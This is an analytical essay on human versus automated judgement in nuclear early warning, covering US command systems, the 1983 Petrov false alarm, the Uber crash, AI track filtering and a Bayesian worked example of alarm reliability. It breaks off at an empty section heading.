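# Human judgement in nuclear early warning as military decisions move to machine speed

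## Nuclear early warning and the question of who judges an alarm

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight and reporting it to the leaders who must respond. It relies on satellites, radars, computers and crews on permanent watch. It is part of nuclear command and control, which specialists usually call NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications). This larger system consists of the people, procedures and communications through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. Most public information concerns the American NC3 system, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it contains 250 separate ground, air and space systems.

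No one designed the US nuclear early-warning system as a whole. In 1957 the United States and Canada completed a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle to watch for Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had developed a missile that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes, and the new radars could not detect it. The US Air Force finished a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and began launching infrared satellites in the 1970s. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces this history and notes that observers often call the result a patchwork.

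### From the satellite to the president

The first sign of an attack would be the heat of rocket exhaust, which American infrared satellites detect within minutes of liftoff, while the engines are still burning. Later, as the missile coasts through space, radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain track it, and computers can use the track to work out where it is going.

Software scans sensor data for signs of a launch and automatically raises an alert when a signal crosses a preset threshold, such as a large enough burst of heat or a ballistic path. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, add that in the United States at least two independent sensor systems must detect the threat before an alert goes out. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* makes the softer claim that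 two sources based on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, help clarify the situation and make the assessment as credible as possible. Officials call this "dual phenomenology". The difference between the two accounts matters because a satellite can report a launch before the warning radars have the missile in view, leaving the crew with one source until then.

The crew works at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where American and Canadian personnel combine the satellite and ground data around the clock, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022). They determine whether an alert is valid, partly by talking to the people at the sensor sites. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how this step worked in the Cold War. The duty director at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attack on North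 America, called the sensor sites while the Pentagon opened a conference line. The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened the continent. The staff did this routinely when other countries fired missiles.

The next step is the attack assessment, the formal statement of how likely it is that an attack is under way. The Department of Defense divides the process into surveillance, correlation (joining sensor data to intelligence), warning and assessment. It says a missile attack assessment combines sensor information with the NORAD commander's own judgement of whether that information is valid. For areas outside North America, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, validates the warning. The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the result in an emergency conference call. The president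 may take advice and, if the crisis allows, consult allies, but only the president can authorise nuclear use.

### Detecting, judging and deciding

Detecting a launch, judging what it means and deciding how to respond are separate tasks, though they are easily confused. Detection is largely a matter of physics, since it establishes whether something hot has risen from the ground and is following a ballistic path. Deciding is a matter of policy and nerve, and the options include launch under attack, which means firing one's own missiles before the incoming warheads land. Context judgement comes between the two, when someone works out what the warning means given the political situation, the other sensors and the known faults of the system.

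An alarm can be false because the sensor is wrong or because the launch it detected is harmless, such as a test or a space rocket. The first happened in 1983, when a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. Better sensors help prevent that kind of error, but they help much less with harmless launches, where the infrared reading is correct and the uncertainty is about why the rocket was fired.

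Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that telling whether a launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of politics and military circumstances that AI systems may lack. Existing American warning systems are semi-automated, and human operators still interpret the incoming data.

The border between detection and judgement can move, though. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to tell whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. This counts as better detection, but if the software discards a track before an officer sees it, it has also made a small part of the judgement. The same applies to the threat-assessment algorithms that, as Saltini and colleagues describe, already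 characterise possible attacks within the American warning network. These are decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions and leave the choice to a person, though how much choice remains depends on what information the software has removed.

### The person and the loop

Writers on military AI describe a person's role by its relation to "the loop", the process of deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it, as when a car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to press a button. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Adaptive cruise control, for example, brakes and accelerates by itself, but the driver can override it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the action in time, as with an airbag.

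A human-machine team is a looser idea, in which people and AI systems share a task and each depends on the other's information and actions. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside fighters in this way, with the pilot giving directions and the software working out how to follow them. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, calls such arrangements "beside-the-loop".

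Whether a person counts as in, on or out of the loop depends partly on how the process is defined. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) illustrates this with cruise control. A driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, including the choice to switch cruise control on, but the same driver doing the same things is on the loop if the process is only controlling speed and following distance. People also disagree about how to classify the pilot with the robot wingmen. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counted a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Defense Department should drop these terms and ask how much control people actually have.

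In nuclear warning, whether a human is in the loop or on it depends on which decision is being considered. The president is in the loop for the launch order, but the crew is at best on the loop for the alert, since the software raises it unprompted. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded NORAD, told a Senate committee that some American systems needed to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, so that decisions could keep up with events. He was speaking of military decisions broadly and wanted people to keep the ones with moral weight, but his own judgement formed part of every missile attack assessment for North America at the time.

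### The 2019 question

A year earlier, William Lawless of Paine College and Ranjeev Mittu, Donald Sofge and Laura Hiatt of the US Naval Research Laboratory had asked where this tendency might end. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams* (2019), introduced a special issue of *AI Magazine* on context. They observed that the Defense Department was shifting to real-time operations, which made it critical for computers to determine context. With Petrov's case in mind, they said the biggest concern about AI was its use to determine the context of a nuclear confrontation with no human in the loop. They asked whether contexts might someday change faster than people can process them, so that AI systems "alone must determine context".

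They defined context broadly, starting from dictionary definitions (the surrounding conditions in which a thing exists or occurs) and a common usage in their own magazine, where context means awareness of a situation. They added a social element, in which context changes when the players, the situation or the norms change, as when a sports team swaps its star for a novice. Context can also be clear, unclear or illusory. Context judgement in nuclear warning is one narrow and very demanding case of this broad concept.

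Lawless and colleagues suggest that if a program automatically finds the interpretation of a situation that improves performance, it may not matter whether the context is real, uncertain or illusory. This is too broad for nuclear early warning, where an officer who sees five missiles on the screen must judge above all whether they are real.

The editorial gives fairly light support for its premise that military decisions are speeding up. It cites drone swarms, the quick responses expected of 5G networks, and announcements of hypersonic missiles by China and Russia. AI also does not necessarily shorten the time for thought. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists shorter decision time among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk and longer decision time among the ways it could lower it.

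### What the Uber car did not share

Lawless and colleagues used a road accident as an example of a machine outpacing a person. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Citing investigators' preliminary findings, they wrote that the car detected her six seconds before impact and selected emergency braking at 1.3 seconds, but the emergency brakes were not operational. The operator took the wheel less than a second before impact. In their reading, the human failed and the machine worked, except that nobody had programmed the car to alert the operator when it detected the woman, which could have given the operator almost five more seconds.

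The final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, contradicts part of this account. The car did detect something 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then alternated between classing the woman as a vehicle and as an unknown object, and at 2.6 seconds classed her as a bicycle. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. It did not place her directly in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

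Even then the operator heard nothing, because Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, during which the software checked the hazard without giving an alert. The company told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would have made the car swerve or brake hard for no reason. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

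So the car detected objects quickly but judged them badly. Had it shared its reading at 5.6 seconds, it would have told the operator about a vehicle that was not in the way. It should instead have reported that its classification kept changing, a sign that the software could not settle what was ahead. Lawless and colleagues were right that the car did not alert the operator, and it stayed silent for a reason that also applies to nuclear warning, where designers have to choose between too many alarms and an alarm that comes too late. They were wrong that the machine had context the human lacked, because neither had it. The NTSB's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the probable cause as the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, with Uber's weak safety culture contributing.

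### Shared context as an answer

As a remedy, Lawless and colleagues proposed that people and machines build context together. The machine would process fast changes and report them to its human teammates, with reasons they could follow, and the people would correct and inform the machine in turn. This aim is hard to object to, and it would have suited the Uber case.

The proposal also gives the machine more authority than the word "shared" suggests. It calls for machines that can take over when a human teammate fails, and cites the Germanwings copilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, killing all 150 people aboard. Software can return an aircraft to a safe condition, such as level flight. A safe condition is much harder to name for a country that seems to be under missile attack. Waiting is safe if the alarm is false, but if the alarm is real, the country may lose its land-based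 missiles.

The proposal rests on a theory of interdependence, which is a research programme and not an established result. The theory holds that members of a good team affect one another so thoroughly that no one can split the team's performance into individual contributions. Lawless (2021), in *Exploring the Interdependence Theory of Complementarity with Case Studies*, hypothesises that a well-fitted team spends less entropy (roughly, disorder) on holding itself together and so has more energy for the task. Lawless also argues that no person or machine can determine a fast-changing context alone, because doing so takes at least two parties who can disagree about what they see.

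That last claim is attractive for nuclear warning, where independent confirmation already applies a similar idea to sensors, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists largely of case studies of the Uber crash, car factories at BMW and Tesla, two US Navy collisions, and citizen boards overseeing nuclear waste. These illustrate the theory, but Lawless chose them to fit it, and none compares teams that share context with similar teams that do not. Even the 2019 editorial says that what shared context means, and whether it improves performance, "is not yet settled".

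### Judging an alarm and ordering a launch

Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about whether a machine should be allowed to order a launch. According to Saltini and colleagues, the automated systems in American nuclear command do not make launch decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2019 question concerns an earlier step, judging whether an alarm is real. A machine that does this need not control any weapons, and it could dismiss a real attack or confirm a false one. The 2022 US nuclear policy review, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, covers this step by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as to executing it. The Biden–Xi wording covers only the decision, so a president could keep sole authority to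 launch and honour that wording while acting on an assessment that no person had checked.

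## What happened at the Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was in command of a bunker at Serpukhov-15, a secret military site south of Moscow. His job was to judge whether an alarm was real, and he had no authority over the missiles that might be launched in response. He correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. The popular claims that he disobeyed orders and prevented a nuclear war are both doubtful.

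In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) notes that almost no documents on such events are available, so historians depend on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. The Soviet military kept the 1983 incident secret. It became public after the Soviet collapse, when General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the country's missile and space defences, published his memoirs in 1993. Petrov's interviews, given decades later, are inconsistent in places.

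### How sunlight became five missiles

The satellites were part of Oko ("eye"), a system that watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what the satellites saw. The one on watch that night, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of a long elliptical orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there the United States was a thin strip at the edge of the Earth, beyond the Arctic.

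The designers had chosen this grazing view to make missiles easier to detect. At that angle, sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds passes through a lot of air before it reaches the satellite, and the air absorbs much of the infrared. A missile soon climbs above most of the air, so its exhaust should stand out against a dark background.

High clouds can interfere with this arrangement because they too lie above most of the absorbing air. They normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so only a little of it reaches the satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected many times more light towards the satellite. Forden and colleagues calculated that, when the alarm sounded, a straight line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, would have led to the sun.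 As other clouds began to reflect the sunlight, the computer registered more launches.

The role of high clouds over Montana has been described as a guess, but other evidence supports the general explanation that reflected light caused the false alarm. According to Podvig, who cites Votintsev's memoirs, an official commission found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a backup satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. Two satellites could then watch the missile fields from very different angles, so a reflection could not blind both at once.

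*Зона ответственности* (Поздеев, 2019), a Russian book for the centenary of Votintsev's birth, includes a colonel's memories of a commission on a false satellite alarm, possibly this one. The colonel blamed the satellite's view crossing the line between day and night, and compared the effect to driving out of a dim tunnel into sunlight. He wanted engineers to collect data on many such crossings and adjust the software to allow for them. Whether a reflection or the day-night crossing caused the alarm, the designers had not prepared the software for that lighting.

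### What the crew saw

Petrov sat behind glass on an upper level, overlooking a hall with about 120 technicians and officers and two large electronic maps. A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability "highest", he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth. The display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". People in the hall jumped up and looked towards him, and he ordered them back to their seats over the intercom.

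Petrov's fullest interview is in Libak's *Nuclear War* (2004), an article for a Danish newspaper. He said the computer had identified the missiles as Minutemen, the main American land-based type. He also remembered the map showing a launch from a base on the east coast, which does not fit the Montana explanation and is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single detail.

The computer assessed the satellite data automatically, and operators could also look directly at the picture from the sensors. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the operators watching the picture saw no missile. Each of the many American test launches Petrov had seen on the same monitors had appeared as a bright funnel that grew longer until it passed out of view, and no funnel appeared this time.

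Petrov told Libak that he and his crew had eight to ten minutes to decide. He told the BBC that no rule limited how long they could take, but everyone knew that each second of delay left the country's leaders with less time.

### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov doubted the alarm partly because his training had taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and five made no sense as the start of a war. He also thought the Americans "a militant nation, but not a suicidal one", and reasoned that they had no national missile defence and would lose at least half their population in a nuclear exchange.

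The political situation could just as well have persuaded Petrov that the alarm was real. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was preparing to place new nuclear missiles in West Germany, and the Soviet leadership feared a surprise attack. Anyone who took high tension as a sign that war was coming would have found the alarm more believable than in a quieter year. Petrov knew these facts but concluded that the alarm was false, because he asked what an American leader would gain by attacking.

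Petrov's other reasons came from his knowledge of the satellite system. The Soviet military had formally accepted it only in December 1982, and Podvig writes that its crews knew it produced false alarms. Petrov was an engineer who had helped set it up. The alert's clarity bothered him because a reported target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions. Shortly before midnight he had also noticed the day-night line crossing the United States on his monitor, and he thought the sudden change might upset the satellite's calculations.

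Petrov's accounts of the system's record are less consistent. He told an interviewer for TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) that the system's builders had designed it to rule out false alarms. Libak, too, wrote that a false alarm had seemed impossible that night, since none had ever occurred in a serious situation. Perhaps Petrov distrusted the system in general but was still shocked to see it fail on this scale.

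The missing funnel was probably his best evidence. The picture came from the same satellite network as the alarm, so it was not strictly independent confirmation, but it did test the software, because people were looking for themselves at what the program had interpreted. A reflection bright enough to cross the program's threshold did not look like a rocket to someone who had watched rockets climb.

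The absence of a ground radar detection, which many accounts stress, was much weaker evidence. Petrov told the Associated Press, in an interview carried in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), that the radars had not confirmed a launch and that he trusted them more than the satellites. But Soviet radars could detect a missile only once it rose above their horizon, at most about 15 minutes before impact, and a missile from Montana took roughly half an hour to arrive. In the eight to ten minutes Petrov had, the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. The lack of a detection became informative only after he had made his report.

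Petrov admitted that the rest was a guess. He put the odds at 50-50 in several interviews. In 2004 he told a reporter that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, according to an article printed in the Sun Journal.

If he really thought a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely, the evidence alone cannot explain his choice, because the decision would depend on which mistake seemed worse. He told TIME that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war, which suggests that he weighed the consequences. But he told the Associated Press that he had no time for such thoughts and only had to decide how far to trust the computer. His interviews do not establish whether he acted on a view about acceptable risk or about how far to trust a sensor, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to copy his judgement in a person or a program.

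### The phone call and the investigation

By his own account, Petrov reported the alarm as a malfunction, but some versions of the story have him keep it to himself. Forden and colleagues wrote that he took no action, and the BBC wrote that he decided not to report the launches, though the same article describes him phoning headquarters.

Petrov told Libak that he first rang the duty officer at the early-warning army's command post, about 100 kilometres away, and blurted out that this was insane. The officer, who could already see the alarm, replied, "Take it easy; do your job." Petrov then firmly reported that the alarm was false, although he was far from certain. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right.

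The next morning a senior commander of the missile defences promised to recommend Petrov for a medal, but he never received one. Instead, a commission ordered by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, reprimanded him for failing to fill in the logbook during the crisis, when he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the military had rushed a flawed system into service.

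Поздеев's book makes that suspicion plausible. The colonel describes three days and nights of argument in a smoke-filled room, as each party tried to blame another. The designers' representatives blamed how the crews operated the equipment. Votintsev, who chaired the commission, insisted the crews were innocent and blamed the developers. If this was the 1983 inquiry, Petrov had a powerful defender on the main point, whatever happened about the logbook.

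Petrov received no further promotion, but he denied that anyone had persecuted him. He kept working shifts in the bunker and left the military in 1984. He told Libak that his wife was ill and needed more care than the job allowed. He died in 2017.

### Whether he broke orders

The BBC calls Petrov's decision a breach of instructions and a dereliction of duty, and his own account gives this some support. He told the BBC that under the protocol the decision had to rest on the computer's readings, and that the people watching the sensor picture were only a support service. The Sun Journal reports that he had written the emergency protocol himself and knew it required him to phone his superiors at once and tell them the country was under attack.

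Petrov's post existed partly so that someone could make the judgement he made. Forden and colleagues describe the centre's task as validating any satellite warning before it went forward, which required the freedom to reject one. Petrov told Libak that the system was so raw that the military largely left engineers like him to interpret the data. His superior told him over the phone to do his job, but did not order him to confirm the attack.

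The reprimand is further evidence of this, because investigators in search of a scapegoat would hardly have settled for a blank logbook if they could have charged Petrov with disobeying orders during a nuclear alert. He most likely set aside the part of the procedure that favoured the computer and used the discretion that the rest of it gave him. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig credits Petrov with "courage and guts" for contradicting a computerised system of which the Soviet military was fiercely proud.

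### Who stood above him

Petrov's bunker, which ran the satellites for one division of the early-warning army, was near the bottom of a long chain of command. The levels above it were, in ascending order, the army's command post, which also received radar data; the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces; and the command centre of the General Staff. Only the General Staff could contact the political leadership and start the procedure for using nuclear weapons.

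Podvig thinks the alarm passed up this chain automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment. If so, Petrov could not have hidden the alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* offers some support, because Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was phoning him for more information. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the website GlobalSecurity, instead describes the incident as a fault in one part of the warning system that never led to a false warning at the higher command posts. The list gives no source for this, and Podvig writes only that the alarm "appears" to have reached the General Staff.

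Either version weakens the legend. If the alarm stopped at the early-warning army, the country's leaders never faced a decision. If it reached them, several other groups of officers had the chance to reject it, and Podvig finds no evidence that any of them were ready to call it a real attack.

### Whether a report of attack would have led to war

The case for the legend that Petrov prevented a nuclear war rests on Soviet fears of an attack in 1983 and on how little time leaders had to decide. According to the BBC, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, argued that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had been told that missiles were coming and had a couple of minutes to choose. In his view, people throughout the Soviet system expected an attack that autumn, and the system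 was prone to mistakes.

This assumes that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, which means firing in response to an alarm without waiting for a nuclear explosion to confirm it. Podvig argues that it had no such plan. Soviet planners had considered the policy in the late 1960s and rejected it, choosing to absorb an attack first and retaliate with whatever survived.

The launch procedure followed from that choice. In peacetime the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the leaders would hold a conference call and could issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even then, the leaders could decline to respond, and Podvig thinks they might have treated a single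 missile or explosion as an accident.

The Soviet Union had reasons to be willing to be hit first. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy the Soviet force in its silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars close to the United States, so its warning would come too late to act on safely. And only a fraction of its weapons had to survive for it to carry out its war plans. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document that Podvig cites, about 15 percent of mobile launchers would remain after an attack, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but still only after the first explosions.

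Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, also played down the danger. He told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm the attack. This is less reassuring than Podvig's version, because radar would confirm an attack before the warheads landed. The disagreement hardly matters for the events of 1983, since sunlight on clouds could produce neither a radar track nor an explosion.

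Podvig's case has its own weak points. It describes what the procedure required, and frightened leaders do not always follow procedure. He acknowledges that the Soviet command system could technically have carried out a launch on warning alone. He was also less confident in 2000, when his article with Forden and Postol called the launch arrangements of 1983 unclear and the incident "all but disastrous". Even a preliminary command would have removed the main peacetime barrier to a launch during a very tense autumn, and allowed a reserve command post to order retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership.

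Even so, Podvig's reading is the stronger one. For this alarm to cause a war, Soviet leaders would have had to abandon their own plans and fire within minutes, on the evidence of one new satellite system, at an enemy who seemed to have launched only five missiles. Podvig concludes that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated" and that someone would probably have recognised the alarm as false in any case. He told Korducki more bluntly that "nobody would've pressed the button". Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right answer sooner. He acted as if his report mattered, and he could not have known how they would react to a different one.

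### What one case can show

The incident shows that a person can catch an error that software has reported with its highest confidence. Petrov did so with information the program did not use: a picture that showed no rocket, the system's short history, and an idea of how a nuclear war would begin.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses the 1983 alarm as one of three case studies of human judgement in nuclear decisions, alongside a NATO exercise later that year and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. All three ended without nuclear use, as did every other known false alarm, and the record includes no real attacks. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would have been right every time so far, so a history of correct dismissals is poor evidence that people can tell a real attack from a false alarm.

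It was also by chance that Petrov was on duty that night. He normally worked in the department that analysed the system's software, and was filling in for a friend. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that any of them would have raised the alarm. Nine years before speaking to the BBC, he had been more cautious, telling Libak that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently.

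In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. The incident, which Podvig takes from a history of Soviet nuclear command, suggests that Petrov may have underrated his colleagues. But an order to raise readiness is easier to doubt than a warning of five missile launches that a computer has rated as highly reliable.

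## How a sensor signal becomes a judgement that an attack is under way

Judging that an attack is under way takes five steps. Sensors detect something, software joins the detections into a track, and the track gets a label such as "missile" or "false". The crew then compares the track with what other sensors show, and someone judges what it means in context. By late 2026 the American military had tested AI on labelling tracks and was asking companies to use it to combine data from different sensors. People still carried out the last step, context judgement.

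### Detecting and tracking

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how American infrared satellites compared each heat source with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar, and a system sensitive enough to detect every missile also detects many of these. The senators called the balance between detecting missiles and avoiding false alerts a continuing problem.

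John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in 2024 that sensors produce more false tracks as they improve, because they become more sensitive.

*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the US Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its 1970s design. The service is preparing to field a new network, and in May, 42 of a planned 154 satellites in one part of that effort were in orbit. According to an internal document described in The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, it was highly likely that critical defects would be discovered only after launch. American crews may therefore have to judge alarms from satellites with undiscovered faults, as Soviet crews did in 1983.

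Agahi suggests that AI could help by monitoring sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to a faulty instrument. This is sensible, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But such software learns what is unusual from a record of normal readings, and a new satellite has only a short record. It also would not necessarily have helped Petrov, because his satellite was not broken.

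Early in an object's flight, its track may show only a wide area where it could land. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and the possible impact points of one appeared to include the United States. Senior officers held a conference to assess the threat. The sensors had correctly detected real missiles, but the track was still too uncertain to show that the launch was harmless.

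The Space Force has recently replaced parts of this system too. It accepted new software for processing satellite data in September 2025, according to Space Operations Command, and a new long-range radar in Alaska that December, according to the U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025).

### Labelling the track

AI has advanced furthest at this step because the workload is large and the records are good. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). That leaves five or six real events a month, where "real" means that there was a missile, whether or not it was part of an attack.

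Sodders describes the project Northrop Grumman was developing. A trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks showed that its algorithms could cut the number of false tracks by 80 percent without losing any real event. That reduction would leave operators about 1,300 tracks a month to look at.

The trial is encouraging, but it gives weaker evidence about missed missiles than about false alarms. If the recorded tracks had the same mix as the monthly traffic, only about 83 of them were real missiles. A filter that misses one missile in fifty would have about a one-in-five chance of catching all 83. Such a filter could miss a single launch, though it would still detect a mass attack.

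Accounts also differ on what the software does with a track it rates as false. Sodders writes that it is meant to show operators fewer false events. Anita McCorvey, who led the winning team, wanted to reduce what operators have to read until "all they have to do is make the final decision". Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would flag a doubtful track but still show it to the operator. A person could correct the software's mistake only if it works as Stengel describes.

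The Space Force expected to accept the software by early 2025, but it is unclear from public sources whether it did. Engineers will have to keep adding data on new weapons to the training set, because the filter may not recognise a missile it was not trained on.

Other uses are less advanced. Agahi proposes that AI compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, which would improve on what satellites were already doing in 1980. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, a March 2026 account of the Space Force's AI plans, mentions a tool that would immediately identify the type of missile operators are tracking, but only as an example of what the service could build. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a military profile of a junior operator, reports that she beat an automated missile-reporting task every time,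 in both speed and accuracy. The profile is flattering and covers only one person, but it suggests that some existing automation is not very good.

### Combining the sensors

The next step is to look for independent confirmation, such as a radar track that matches a satellite's infrared reading. Hart and Goldwater expected a coastal radar to pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the northern radars to pick up land-based missiles several minutes after that.

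In 1980 the satellites and coastal radars sent their data straight to four command posts, and NORAD also sent its own analysis to three of them. Comparing displays of the direct data and NORAD's analysis can expose a computer fault but not a sensor fault, because both displays start from the same sensor reading.

The Pentagon wants AI to do much more of this work. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, published *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for software to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one constantly updated picture. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presented the plan as a response to the short timelines and unclear data of wartime missile defence. The software must display a result within five seconds of receiving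 data, and preferably within two. It must also explain its reasoning, give a confidence score and record where each piece of data came from.

In the notice, the Pentagon asks for alerts that suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated process, so the same product could be used with or without a person checking it. It also asks for software that attributes events to particular actors and finds patterns in how threats behave, tasks that involve some context judgement. The notice is a request for proposals, with replies due on 24 September, so it is not evidence that any company can deliver what the Pentagon wants. It covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning.

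### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how far an alarm should change someone's mind. It is simplest in odds form:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, divided by the chance of an alarm if there is no attack. The prior is the probability of an attack before the alarm.

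The numbers in this example are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 nights without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. The odds of an attack are 1 to 99,999 before the alarm and 990 to 99,999 after it, so the probability that an attack is under way is now about 1 percent.

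Even an accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks in 100 million nights, and the sensor caught 990 of them. If it also gave about 100,000 false alarms, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Suppose a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990, to almost 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91 percent. If the two sensors share the fault that set off the first alarm, the second would have sounded whether or not there was an attack, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the probability stays at about 1 percent. Warning systems pair infrared with radar to reduce the risk of such shared faults.

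Finally, suppose there is only one sensor, but the alarm comes in a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 100. The single alarm then raises the probability of an attack to about 91 percent. Context enters the calculation as the prior. Moving from the quiet night to the crisis raised the odds about a thousandfold, almost exactly as much as the second independent sensor did.

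| Illustrative case | Prior | Chance of attack after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent alarms | 1 in 100,000 | about 91% |
| Two alarms, with a fully shared fault | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| Two alarms, where a false alarm in the first sensor also sets off the second 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
| One alarm in a crisis | 1 in 100 | about 91% |
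| One alarm in a crisis, while an independent sensor that should see the attack shows nothing | 1 in 100 | about 9% |

The fourth row is probably the most realistic, because two sensors that use different physics can still share a computer, a communications line or a maintenance crew. Even a modest overlap removes most of the value of the second alarm. The last row shows that the absence of a second alarm is also evidence, provided the second sensor has had time to detect an attack.

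In practice, an alarm also includes the number of missiles, their type and their origin, all of which affect the likelihood ratio. Petrov believed that no one would start a war with five missiles, which amounts to claiming that this alarm was much more likely to come from a fault than an attack.

### The test program at NORAD, 1979

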